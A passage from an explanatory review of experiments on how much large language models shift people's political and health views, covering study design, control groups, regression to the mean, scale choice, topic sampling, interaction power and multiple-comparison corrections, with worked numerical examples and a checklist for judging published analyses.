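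It isn't clear why the information prompt stopped helping. Ratings of the transcripts show that the models did follow it, using more sources and numbers and fewer moral appeals. Perhaps newer models, when just asked to persuade, already give listeners as many facts as they can use. A count of claims like the one in the British experiments would help test that. With only two issues, the results are also a narrow basis for comparison with the British experiments, which covered about 700.

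### Strategies found in successful conversations

A researcher can also let models argue without assigned strategies and look for what the successful conversations have in common. This takes little effort and can reveal tactics that nobody thought to test. Chen, Kalla and Le gave GPT-5 mini batches of conversations from different models and prompts and asked what might explain the differences in persuasiveness. They compiled ten strategies from its answers, and GPT-5.2 then rated how strongly each of 4,790 conversations used each strategy, on a scale from 1 to 5. A research assistant also rated 100 of the conversations, and these ratings correlated positively with GPT-5.2's for all ten strategies.

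Calls to action, such as suggesting that the listener sign a petition or phone a representative, had the strongest positive relationship with persuasion. Each extra point on the rating for calls to action was associated with 0.379 points more movement on the five-point attitude scale. Rebutting the listener's position was associated with 0.334 points less movement per rating point, and hedging with 0.117 points less. The figure for sources and numbers was 0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero.

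The researchers warn that the model may have changed its strategy in response to a receptive listener. A model is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who has just said "good point, I hadn't thought of that", and it has more to rebut when the listener keeps objecting. One would therefore expect the two largest relationships in the data even if calls to action and rebuttals had no effect.

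Such a false effect can be large. Suppose half of all listeners are receptive and move 10 points whatever the model does, and the other half move 2. The model makes a call to action in 80% of conversations with receptive listeners and 20% of conversations with the rest. Listeners who get a call to action move 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points on average, and those who don't move 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. The 4.8-point gap arises entirely because the model uses the tactic more often with receptive listeners.

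Chen, Kalla and Le repeated their analysis within each model, within each prompt and within each combination of the two, and the results hardly changed. This makes it unlikely that differences between models produced the relationships, but receptive listeners could still explain them, since they turn up in conversations with every model. Adjusting for the listener's first answer doesn't solve this problem, because two people who both start at 30 can react very differently to the first argument, and the model's later messages can depend on those reactions.

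One partial remedy is to rate only what the model wrote before the listener's first reply, since it could not yet have adapted to their reactions. A better one is to use the ratings to form hypotheses, and then randomly instruct the model either to end with a call to action or to avoid one. That experiment would be easy to run and far more informative than another few thousand transcripts.

### Customisation and conversation

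In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues compared the idea that a persuasive message should fit the listener with the idea that it should make the listener think about it actively. In May 2024, they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on controversial topics in schools with 1,819. They randomly assigned each person to one of four strategies or to a control, which was a message or chat about board games. GPT-4 wrote all the arguments.

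| Strategy | Had the listener's personal details | Back-and-forth conversation | Offered new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic message | No | No | Yes |
| Microtargeted message | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct persuasion | Yes | Yes, six turns | Yes |
| Motivational interview | Yes | Yes, six turns | No |

In a motivational interview, a counselling technique, the persuader asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change. The researchers expected it to work best and the generic message to work worst. Most strategies moved people by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no clear advantage for customisation or conversation. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no clear effect. The researchers calculated that the experiments could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so any advantage of the more elaborate strategies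 was probably small.

Each row of the table changes one main feature from the row above, which makes the results easier to interpret. Comparing the generic message with the microtargeted one isolates the effect of customisation, and comparing the microtargeted message with direct persuasion comes close to isolating the effect of conversation. The generic message and direct persuasion differ in both features, so a difference between their results could come from either or both.

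Argyle and colleagues also converted everything GPT-4 wrote for each person into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and plotted the lists in two dimensions. Texts from the same strategy clustered together, so the writing did differ between strategies. The researchers then had GPT-4o summarise the text for each person in one sentence, and plotted the summaries. These overlapped heavily across strategies, which suggests that the core arguments were much the same and only the presentation differed. This is a good check, but a one-sentence summary leaves out the number of facts and their quality, and the British experiments suggest that the number of facts matters.

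The finding on conversation conflicts with those experiments, in which a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a 200-word message it wrote. A conversation can contain much more information than a message that short, so part of the advantage may come from the extra claims rather than the exchange itself. A researcher could separate these effects by giving some people a transcript's arguments as a single text of the same length.

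Argyle and colleagues tested the strategies only on people who disagreed with the argued side and people who started out neutral, who made up more than a quarter of each sample. Because of a programming error, all the neutral participants in the immigration experiment heard the liberal side. No strategy stood out among liberals or conservatives separately, but some of these groups had only 50 to 90 people per strategy, too few to detect modest differences. The experiments also can't show how the strategies work on people who already agree. A motivational interview might do better with them, since they have more reasons of their own for the model to draw out.

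Personal details also made little difference in the British experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model the listener's first answer and their written explanation of it, and in some conditions also trained models on nine further details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than one point.

### Aiming at the belief behind the view

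It is hard to tell from a person's age and party why they hold a particular view. Velez, Liu and Clifford tested more specific tailoring in *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025). In two experiments, a language model asked people about an issue on which they held a strong attitude and identified a belief that each person described as central to that attitude (a "focal belief"). Participants then received a factual argument against that belief, an argument against another relevant belief that they hadn't mentioned (a "distal belief"), or a placebo.

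Someone might oppose the death penalty mainly because courts sometimes convict innocent people. An argument that wrongful convictions in capital cases are very rare would address this focal belief, while an argument that executions deter murder would address a distal one. Both arguments support the death penalty and differ only in which belief they target.

Both kinds of argument weakened the beliefs they addressed, and the effect lasted at least a week. Arguments against focal beliefs also changed people's attitudes more, and for longer. This helps explain why correcting a factual mistake so often leaves a person's overall view unchanged, because the view may not have depended on the mistaken belief. All the arguments opposed strongly held views, so the experiments tested only misaligned listeners.

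This need not contradict the tiny gain that Hackenburg and colleagues got from showing the model people's own explanations of their views, because the comparisons are different. Velez, Liu and Clifford compared an argument against the central belief with one deliberately aimed elsewhere. In an ordinary conversation, a model without background information can still find out what someone cares about, because the person tells it. Giving it the explanation in advance may save only a turn or two.

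The quality of the arguments needs checking in this design too. A participant who explains their main reason gives the model something concrete to answer, so the argument against the focal belief may be more specific or better written, regardless of how important the belief is. People who hold neither belief strongly could rate both sets of arguments blind to show how similar they are in quality.

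Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI*, also studied misaligned listeners. In two experiments with 1,035 people, chatbots used different communication styles to oppose each person's most polarised political views, which then became less extreme. Regression to the mean may explain some of that change, since the researchers selected extreme first answers, but it would not favour any one style.

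### A speaker from the listener's own party

People may find an argument more persuasive when it sounds like it comes from their own side. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 4,955 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. GPT-4 wrote short messages for and against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. It wrote them as a Democrat, as a Republican or without a role. The messages could not name a party or refer openly to liberals or conservatives. Each participant read one message on each issue.

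Speakers from both parties argued both sides, as in the simulated debates by Elbouanani and colleagues, so for each side, some listeners heard a speaker whose party matched theirs and others heard one whose party clashed with it. Matched messages were more persuasive than clashing ones, by 1.71 points when they argued for a proposition and 0.58 points when they argued against it, but neither difference was statistically significant. Compared with messages written without a role, matched messages were 1.23 points more persuasive when they argued for a proposition and 1.28 points less persuasive when they argued against it. These differences were not significant either.

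Matching made arguments more persuasive on some individual issues, by 4.26 points for the case that elections are rigged and 3.69 points for the case against vaccine mandates. Both are positions of the political right, but matching had no such effect for arguments about deportations. The researchers used only three messages for each combination of issue, side and speaker, so one unusually good or bad message could account for much of a difference this size.

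Participants correctly identified the speaker's party only 46% of the time, so the prompt may not have produced the intended strategy. Half of the speakers were arguing against their party's usual position, which may have made them harder to recognise. The result suggests that telling GPT-4 to argue in a party's language has little effect on average, but it is much weaker evidence about speakers whom listeners recognise as members of their own party.

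The study included both aligned and misaligned listeners but did not measure anyone's prior belief. Party is a rough substitute, since an analysis by party would treat a Republican who supports vaccine mandates like any other Republican, even though that person is aligned with the argument for mandates. In this experiment, "matched" means that the speaker and listener share a party, so a matched speaker could still defend the side the listener rejects.

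### The same message with a different source

In all these experiments, the words differed between strategies. An experiment on the source instead keeps the words the same and changes only who people believe wrote them. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, gave people messages that argued against their existing position on a policy issue, so all the listeners were misaligned. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages* (Walsh, 2025) reports that the researchers prepared the messages themselves and told some participants that an AI had written them and others that a person had. Another version of the work, *How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views*, reports four preregistered studies with 2,061 participants in total.

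People were more receptive to the opposing message when they thought it came from an AI. They saw the AI as less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them. In the third experiment they were also more willing to share the message and look for more information. In the fourth they felt less animosity towards the other side, but none of these results shows that people changed their views.

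*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) measured changes of view among 1,601 Americans. Each read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or gave no author. Support moved by 9.74 points on average, but the study had no control group, so the messages may not have caused all of that change. The effect with the AI label differed from the effect with no label by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and was 1.04 points smaller than with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80 for the difference).

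About 92% of those who saw a label believed it, so the lack of a difference isn't due to people ignoring the labels. However, Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose little-discussed policies on which people would be open to persuasion, and they did not select participants by prior belief. Their sample therefore mixed aligned and misaligned listeners, many of whom probably lacked firm views. The AI label might still matter for committed opponents, whom Lu and colleagues studied.

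Experiments on conspiracy theories come closer to that case, because their listeners believe the claims the model argues against. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no evidence that presenting the model as a human expert made it less persuasive, and they attribute its persuasiveness to the facts it supplied. Ballot and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a result in the opposite direction from the Stanford experiments. When participants thought they were talking with an AI, they judged the conversation less neutral, by about half a standard deviation, and more threatening to their freedom, by about a quarter. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that the study had 554 participants and that beliefs in COVID-19 conspiracy theories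 fell further when people thought their partner was human.

Whether an AI seems impartial may depend on whom people compare it with. In a policy dispute, people may assume that a human author who disagrees with them is a political opponent, so an AI may look neutral by comparison. They have less reason to assume this about a person who discusses a disease with them. The AI can also lose its advantage if people come to see it as partisan. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that participants rated a model 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive when the researchers strongly portrayed it as politically biased.

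A researcher who compares strategies should therefore tell every participant the same thing about the speaker. Even then, a strategy can change who participants think is speaking. A model may pass for a human when it tells a moving personal story but not when it lists twenty statistics. The researcher can check for this by asking participants at the end who they think wrote the message. In the role-play experiment by Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, participants attributed GPT-4's messages to an AI about 22% of the time and the human experts' messages 25% of the time, so they could not tell the two apart.

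## Calculating the effect of a strategy

At the end of the experiment, the researcher has each listener's topic, argued side, strategy, and ratings of the proposition before and after the conversation. For listeners in the control group, the argued side is the side on their label. Calculating a strategy's effect from these records takes little more than subtraction and averaging, but careless averaging can rank the wrong strategy first.

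### Movement toward the argued side

Call the ratings before and after the conversation *b*₀ and *b*₁, and let *s* be +1 if the model argued for the proposition and −1 if it argued against. The signed change is

*d* = *s*(*b*₁ − *b*₀)

A listener who goes from 30 to 38 has a signed change of 8 after hearing the case for the proposition and −8 after hearing the case against it. Without this adjustment for side, movements toward the two sides would largely cancel, so an experiment in which every argument worked could show no average change.

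*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) calculates the same number differently. The study tested whether people change their views less after a short warning that models can be prompted to persuade. When the model argued for lower agreement, Orchinik and Rand subtracted the ratings from 100, so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the model's side.

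The effect of a strategy in a group of listeners is its average signed change minus the control group's:

*E*(strategy, group) = average *d* with the strategy − average *d* in the control group

Both averages must come from the same group, because regression to the mean pushes aligned and misaligned listeners in opposite directions. Each group also contains supporters and opponents of the proposition, who should count equally. The overall effect of the strategy then gives the two groups equal weight:

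*E*(strategy) = ½*E*(strategy, aligned) + ½*E*(strategy, misaligned)

The strategy-by-alignment interaction is the difference between two strategies in how much more they move misaligned listeners than aligned ones:

[*E*(1, misaligned) − *E*(1, aligned)] − [*E*(2, misaligned) − *E*(2, aligned)]

Researchers don't need a control group to compare two strategies within a group, because the control group's average cancels out of the difference. They need one only to measure the size of each strategy's effect. Orchinik and Rand had no group that skipped the persuasive conversation, and their model argued against most people's first answers. They therefore caution that the 8.42 points people moved when given no warning are not a clean estimate of persuasion, although the comparison between people with and without the warning is clean.

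The average change in opinion also doesn't show how many people moved, because a few large shifts can raise the average without raising that number much. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), human-written arguments moved people further on average than a language model's (0.833 against 0.721 points on an opinion scale), but the model's arguments moved a larger share of people in the intended direction. The estimates were too imprecise to establish either ranking (the model's average had a margin of ±0.457). Still, because the two measures can give different rankings, researchers should choose their main measure before they see the data.

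### A ranking that reverses

Suppose an experiment gives these control-corrected effects, in points:

| Strategy | Aligned listeners | Misaligned listeners | Equal shares | Shares actually reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | 4.2 (80% aligned) |
| Stories | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.6 (20% aligned) |

Evidence moves aligned listeners by 3 points and misaligned listeners by 9, while stories move them by 3 and 5. If 80% of the people who got evidence were aligned, its average effect was 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.2 points. If only 20% of the people who got stories were aligned, the average effect of stories was 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6 points. Stories would then have the higher average effect, although they work no better than evidence in either group.

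The first two columns show changes of view that are already corrected for drift, so asking people their view beforehand or adding a control group doesn't prevent this error. A fair comparison uses the same mix of people for both strategies. If a share *p* of each audience is aligned, evidence moves people by 9 − 6*p* points and stories by 5 − 2*p*. The gap is 4(1 − *p*), so evidence moves people at least as much as stories do for any *p*. With equal shares, the figures are 6 and 4 points, and with an audience that is 70% aligned, they are 4.8 and 3.6. A campaign can reasonably weight the results by the shares in its own audience, as long as it uses the same weights for both strategies.

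Random assignment within bands of prior belief keeps the audiences similar within an experiment, but not across studies. If one study tests evidence in arguments against each listener's view, and another tests stories in arguments for one fixed side, comparing their results could produce almost any ranking of the strategies.

### A regression with prior belief and topic

Splitting listeners into two groups treats someone at 55 like someone at 95. A regression can use the whole rating and combine many topics. Let *x* = *s*(*b*₀ − 50)/10, which measures in steps of ten points how far the listener already leans toward the argued side. Someone who answers 80 has an *x* of 3 if the model argues for the proposition and −3 if it argues against. For a listener on topic *j*, the model is

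*d* = α*ⱼ* + λ*s* + β*x* + Σ*ₖ* *T*ₖ(τₖ + γₖ*x* + *u*ₖⱼ) + *e*

Here *T*ₖ is 1 if the listener heard strategy *k* and 0 otherwise, so everything inside the brackets vanishes for the control group.

| Term | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| α*ⱼ* | Average signed change on topic *j* in the control group, for someone who starts at 50. With random labels it should be near zero. |
| λ*s* | Drift toward or away from agreeing with propositions, whichever side the listener was assigned |
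| β*x* | Drift that depends on the first answer, mostly regression to the mean |
| τₖ | Effect of strategy *k* on someone who starts at 50, on an average topic |
| γₖ*x* | How much that effect changes with each ten points of prior agreement with the argued side |
| *u*ₖⱼ | How much better or worse strategy *k* works on topic *j* than on an average topic |
| *e* | Everything else about the listener and the conversation |

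Suppose aligned listeners in the example average *x* = 3 and misaligned ones average *x* = −3. Evidence then has τ = 6 and γ = −1, and stories have τ = 4 and γ = −⅓. The difference between the two γ values is the strategy-by-alignment interaction, now measured per ten points of prior belief. The researcher can add a term for each strategy multiplied by *s* to find out whether one side was easier to argue.

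The meaning of τ depends on the level of prior agreement at which *x* is zero. If the researcher had measured prior agreement from 0 instead of 50, τ would be the effect on someone who completely rejects the argued side, which is 11 points for evidence and about 5.7 for stories. Neither is the average effect, though readers often mistake such coefficients for it. The model also assumes that the effect changes at a constant rate with prior belief, so calculating the effects separately in each band is a useful check.

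Leaving out the interaction term γ can hide large differences in a strategy's effect between people with different prior attitudes. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) compares differently trained versions of a model across ten political topics. The planned analysis assumed that prior attitude had the same relationship with attitude change in every condition, but this did not hold. In a second analysis that included the interaction, one version's predicted advantage over another was 0.146 scale points among people with low starting scores, 0.075 among those with middle scores and 0.019 among those with high scores. The differences between conditions also varied significantly by topic.

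Some researchers compare average changes without adjusting for the first answer. With a retest reliability of 0.8, a group that starts 5 points higher by chance will change by about 1 point less, regardless of what it heard. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how conversations with language models shift people's values, reports analyses with and without this adjustment, and their results agree. In the regression above, the strategy effects are the same whether the outcome is the change or the final answer, because the regression already includes prior belief and side as predictors.

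When listeners take part on several topics, the statistical model needs an additional term for each listener, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. In their comparison of language models with expert persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues included a term for each listener and a term for each persuader, and adjusted for how many conversations the listener had already had. Without the persuader term, the analysis would treat twenty conversations with one gifted debater as twenty independent pieces of evidence about debaters.

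### Room to move

Suppose the model uses evidence to argue for a proposition. Supporters who start at 85 out of 100 move up 3 points, and opponents who start at 25 move up 9. Supporters had only 15 points of room to move and opponents had 75, so supporters moved 20% of the available room and opponents 12%. Whether evidence works better on people who disagree therefore depends on whether the researcher measures the change in points or as a share of the available room.

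The ends of the scale also limit how far people can move away from the argument. In *Tailored Truths*, people who started out neutral accounted for 8% of the interactions but 44% of the cases in which someone moved away from the model's side. One likely reason is that someone who starts at the end of the scale opposite the model's side cannot move further from it.

Dividing a group's control-corrected effect by its average room is safer than dividing each person's change by their own available room. People's answers are noisy, and the individual measure can turn that noise into a large apparent effect. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), in which the listeners are language models, uses an individual measure called "normalized change". It divides movement toward the target by the distance to the target, and movement away by the distance to the opposite end. Suppose an aligned listener at 90 is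 equally likely to answer 95 or 85 the second time. An answer of 95 scores 5/10 = 0.50 and an answer of 85 scores −5/90 = −0.06, so noise alone produces an average "persuasion" of 22%. A misaligned listener at 10 would show −22% for the same reason.

Rohrer and Arslan (2021) show with simulated data that a ceiling can create an interaction where none exists. A ceiling limits how much change can be measured in the group closer to it, so an ordinary regression estimates a weaker effect for that group. They recommend a censored regression, which treats an answer at the top of the scale as "this much or more", or an ordinal regression, which doesn't assume equal steps between answers. In their simulations, the false interaction disappeared with these models. Both models assume that views continue beyond the end of the scale. That seems reasonable for how strongly people feel, but less so for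 ratings of how probable a claim is, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

The difficulty remains even when nobody is near the ceiling. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates it with a 100-kilometre drive. Driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but the same increase from 60 to 70 saves about 14. Similarly, nobody knows whether moving from 25 to 34 on the scale is a bigger change of mind than moving from 85 to 88. Stretching one part of the scale can remove an interaction unless the plotted lines cross, as they would if evidence worked better on opponents and stories worked better on supporters.

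If two groups of listeners start at the same place and hear different strategies, they use the same part of the scale, so stretching it generally can't change which group ends up higher. On any sensible scale, evidence in the worked example beats stories among misaligned listeners, and the two tie among aligned listeners. Stretching the scale can change the result of a comparison between aligned and misaligned listeners, because they start at different places.

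### When the scale decides the ranking

Averaging across groups can bring the problem back when each strategy is better for one of them. Suppose aligned listeners have 15 points of room and misaligned listeners 75:

| Strategy | Aligned | Misaligned | Average in points | Average share of room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 6 | 13% |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20% |

Strategy A has the larger average effect in points, while strategy B has the larger average effect as a share of the room participants had to move. The researcher should report both averages, along with each group's effects and average starting view, and say that the overall ranking depends on the scale. Choosing the scale that favours a preferred strategy would mislead readers even if every number were correct.

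The practical decision being made sometimes determines which scale matters. Rohrer and Arslan give the invented example of a mentoring programme that cuts resignations from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. The absolute reduction is larger for on-site staff (13.9 percentage points versus 3.4), but the relative reduction is larger for remote staff (76% versus 30%). A company that wants to keep as many people as possible this year should mentor the on-site staff. Similarly, a campaign that needs a majority cares about how many people cross from opposition to support, and gains little when a supporter moves from 85 to 95.

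Counting only people who cross a threshold can change a ranking. In the minimum-wage part of the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, Grok 4 beat GPT-4.1 by 12.7 to 11.7 percentage points when they counted people on the argued side, but it came last on the full five-point scale. The one-point lead could easily be chance, since each estimate has a standard error of 1.1 points.

A percentage reduction can also give an incomplete picture. Orchinik and Rand report that warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1%. When they pooled the same experiments in points, the reduction was 2.06 points, about a quarter of the 8.42 points that people moved without a warning. The two pooled figures weight topics and studies differently, so they needn't match, but a reader who sees only "roughly one-half" won't know about the smaller figure. The percentage also depends on whether the baseline is corrected for drift.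 If drift accounted for 2 points with or without a warning, a fall in the total from 8 points to 4 would mean the real effect fell from 6 to 2, or by two thirds.

### Why more participants can't replace more topics

Researchers usually want to know how well a strategy works in general, not just on the topics they happened to pick. Suppose the effect of evidence varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 4 points. With ten randomly chosen topics, the average has a standard error of 4/√10, or about 1.3 points, even if the researcher measures the effect on each topic perfectly. More participants reduce only the remaining error. If *J* is the number of topics, *N* the number of listeners (half of them in the control group) and σ the spread of their answers after adjusting for prior belief, the standard error is

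√(4²/*J* + 4σ²/*N*)

With σ at 15 points, this gives:

| Topics | Listeners | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 1.28 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 0.92 |

Quadrupling the number of topics reduces the error by more than a third at little extra cost, while using ten times as many listeners reduces it by about a tenth.

Clifford and Rainey (2025), in *The Limits (and Strengths) of Single-Topic Experiments*, calculated how misleading one topic can be, using realistic values from an experiment on party cues. With 1,000 participants, the 95% confidence interval from a randomly chosen topic contains the typical effect across topics only 72% of the time. This falls to 67% if the topic is chosen because it should produce a large effect. With 3,000 participants and a randomly chosen topic, it falls to 51%, because the interval narrows around the effect for that topic. Clifford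 and Rainey don't conclude that small samples are better. A single topic can efficiently show that an effect exists, but it is a poor guide to the effect's typical size.

In the talk *Topic Sampling* (2023), Rainey, Clifford and Leeper recommend listing every topic in the population, drawing about 25 to 50 at random, and recruiting roughly 20 to 50% more respondents than a single-topic study would need. A hierarchical model like the regression above then treats the topic effects *u*ₖⱼ as draws from a common distribution. It pulls the noisiest topic estimates toward the average and estimates how much the effects vary across topics. Researchers should report this variation alongside the average effect.

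Uncertainty about which of two strategies is better depends on how much the gap between them varies across topics. If both do well on housing and badly on abortion, the effect of the topic cancels out. But suppose evidence beats stories by 2 points on average, and that gap has a standard deviation of 3 points across topics. With ten topics, the standard error is almost 1 point, and adding more listeners can't reduce it further.

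### How many listeners an interaction needs

An interaction is a difference between differences, so it is noisier than a simple comparison. Gelman (2023) works through the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. If *N* people are split evenly between two treatments and two kinds of listener, the standard error is 2σ/√*N* for the difference between the treatments and 4σ/√*N* for the interaction. If the interaction is also half as large as the average difference, the ratio of the effect to its standard error is four times smaller for the interaction, so detecting it just as reliably takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

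How many times more listeners it takes to detect the interaction than the average effect depends on the size of the interaction. In the worked example, evidence beats stories by 2 points on average, and the interaction is 4 points. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true value must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. If σ is 15, either effect requires about 1,760 listeners across the two strategies. An interaction of only 1 point would require about 28,000. These figures leave out the variation among topics, so a claim about topics in general needs more.

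In the smaller study, with 1,760 listeners, a true interaction of 1 point has only about a 10% chance of reaching significance. Only large estimates pass the test, so the significant ones average about 3.4 points, more than three times the true value. A literature made up of such results would report many large interactions that later studies fail to find.

A common shortcut is to test each group separately. Suppose a strategy moves misaligned listeners by 5 points and aligned listeners by 3, each with a standard error of 2. Only the first effect is significant, but the effects differ by just 2 points, with a standard error of 2.8, so there is no evidence of an interaction.

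A non-significant interaction doesn't show that two effects are equal either. An equivalence test can show that the difference between them is negligible, if the researcher first sets the largest difference that would count as negligible. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) varies the country that a model supposedly comes from. It reports differences in attitude change between nationalities and between topics that are statistically equivalent to zero within ±0.28 standard deviations. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, that margin would be ±7 points, which is too wide to rule out the 4-point interaction in the example.

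### Fixing the analysis in advance

A matched stance experiment allows many comparisons, which raises the chance of a false positive. Five strategies give ten pairwise comparisons, and the researcher could repeat each one for aligned and misaligned listeners, for every topic, and in points or percentages. If the strategies did not differ and the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about 40%.

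Preregistration, or publishing the plan before collecting data, limits this freedom. The plan should specify the signed outcome, the bands of prior belief, the weights for the groups, the regression, the rules for excluding people and the few comparisons that will count as the main result. It should also cover what happens if an assumption fails, as one did in *Successive Training Stages*. Readers can then compare the plan with the article, which *Deflecting the Value Compass* makes easy by explaining that it reworded its four registered questions but did not add or drop any.

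For the remaining comparisons, researchers can use a stricter threshold for significance. Frantzi and colleagues used Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false positive. With five tests, the smallest *p*-value has to be at most 0.05/5, the next at most 0.05/4, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It compares the five *p*-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The largest *p*-value that is at or below its threshold is significant, and so are all the smaller ones. Given *p*-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.600, two results are significant under Holm's method and four under Benjamini–Hochberg.

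Holm's method suits a short list of main claims, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search through many possibilities. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg when they tested whether 14 characteristics of listeners changed the models' advantage over human persuaders. Two characteristics, prior attitude and knowledge of the issue, remained significant after the correction. The team did not adjust its preregistered main comparisons, as is common when each one answers a separate question.

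### A checklist for published analyses

1. **Prior belief.** Did the researchers ask for people's views before the argument, or did they guess them from party, age or later answers?
2. **Sides.** Did people in both camps hear both sides of the same topics, with chance deciding who heard which?
3. **Control.** Did the researchers subtract the change in a control group, scored toward the same side and within the same group of listeners?
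4. **Audience.** Did every strategy reach the same mix of aligned and misaligned listeners? If not, recalculate the averages with equal weights.
5. **Missing people.** Did the main analysis keep everyone on the assigned side and strategy, and did similar numbers drop out of each group?
6. **Scale.** Can you see each group's starting average and effect in points, and does the ranking hold as a share of the available room?
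7. **Topics.** How many were there, how did the researchers choose them, and does the standard error include the variation among them?
8. **Interactions.** Is there a direct test of the difference between groups, with a confidence interval, or only one significant result beside one that isn't?
9. **Plan.** Do the main comparisons match the preregistration, and how many others did the researchers try?

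## How large the measured effects are

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had people debate either GPT-4 or another person, and randomly assigned the sides. Few other experiments come as close to a matched stance design. The table compares this experiment with seven others.

| Experiment | Prior belief measured | Sides the model argued | Listeners | Strategy randomised | Control group |
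|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Yes | Both, at random | Aligned and misaligned | With or without personal details | No, only debates between people |
| Frantzi and colleagues (feminism) | Yes | Both, at random | Aligned and misaligned | No | Yes |
| Argyle and colleagues | Yes | Both, against the listener's view | Misaligned and neutral | Four strategies | Yes |
| Costello and colleagues (*Just the Facts*) | Yes | Against the listener's theory | Misaligned | Conversation or single message | Yes |
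| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) | Yes | One per topic | Aligned and misaligned | Eight prompts | Yes |
| Chen, Kalla and Le, first experiment | Yes | One per topic | Aligned and misaligned | Two prompts | Yes |
| Chen, Kalla and Le, second experiment | Yes | Both, against the listener's view | Misaligned | Two prompts | Yes |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) | Yes | One per topic | Aligned and misaligned | Only message length and speed | Yes |

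None of the eight studies has every feature. Salvi and colleagues had no group that didn't debate the topic, and Frantzi and colleagues covered only one topic and didn't compare several strategies. In the two largest studies, both by Hackenburg and his colleagues, the model argued only one side of each topic, so the most precise estimates of how far models move people are of little use for comparing the two sides of a topic.

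### The first comparisons with human writers

Early experiments mostly tested whether a model's written arguments could match a person's. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai and colleagues randomly gave people messages written by humans or by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. According to Salvi and colleagues, the two kinds of message had comparable effects across several policy issues. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists two comparisons from this work, one using GPT-3 with 600 participants and one using GPT-3.5 with 1,008. The messages were under 200 words, and participants rated their support for the policy on a 101-point scale.

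In 2024 Anthropic compared several generations of its own models in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it and rated their support again. The claims covered both sides of 28 topics. Newer models tended to be more persuasive than older ones, and arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model, changed views about as much as human-written ones did. Anthropic chose emerging issues on which few people hold firm views, so the result may not apply to topics like the death penalty.

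Salvi and colleagues studied live debates instead of single messages. They had 20 online workers rate how much they agreed with each of 60 topics and how easy it would be to debate. They dropped the ten topics with the largest gap between the numbers of workers who agreed and disagreed, then the 20 that seemed hardest to debate. The remaining 30 ranged from topics on which opinions were mild, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation, to whether colleges should consider race in admissions.

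Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before they knew which side they would argue. They then had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, after which they rated their agreement again. In some debates, one side could see the opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

People who debated GPT-4 when it had access to their personal details had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated another person (95% confidence interval 26.3 to 161.4%). When GPT-4 did not have those details, the odds were 21.3% higher, which was not statistically significant. These results come from 820 participants. The published version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), added 40 debates between pairs of people, bringing the total to 900 participants.

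The two results don't by themselves establish that personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive. The odds were about 50% higher with the details than without (1.817 / 1.213), but that difference needs its own statistical test. Each participant also spent ten minutes arguing the opposite side from GPT-4, and thinking up reasons for a position can strengthen belief in it. The debates are therefore a fair test of GPT-4 against human opponents, but they don't show how far GPT-4 would move someone who only listened and replied.

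### Arguing for opposing candidates

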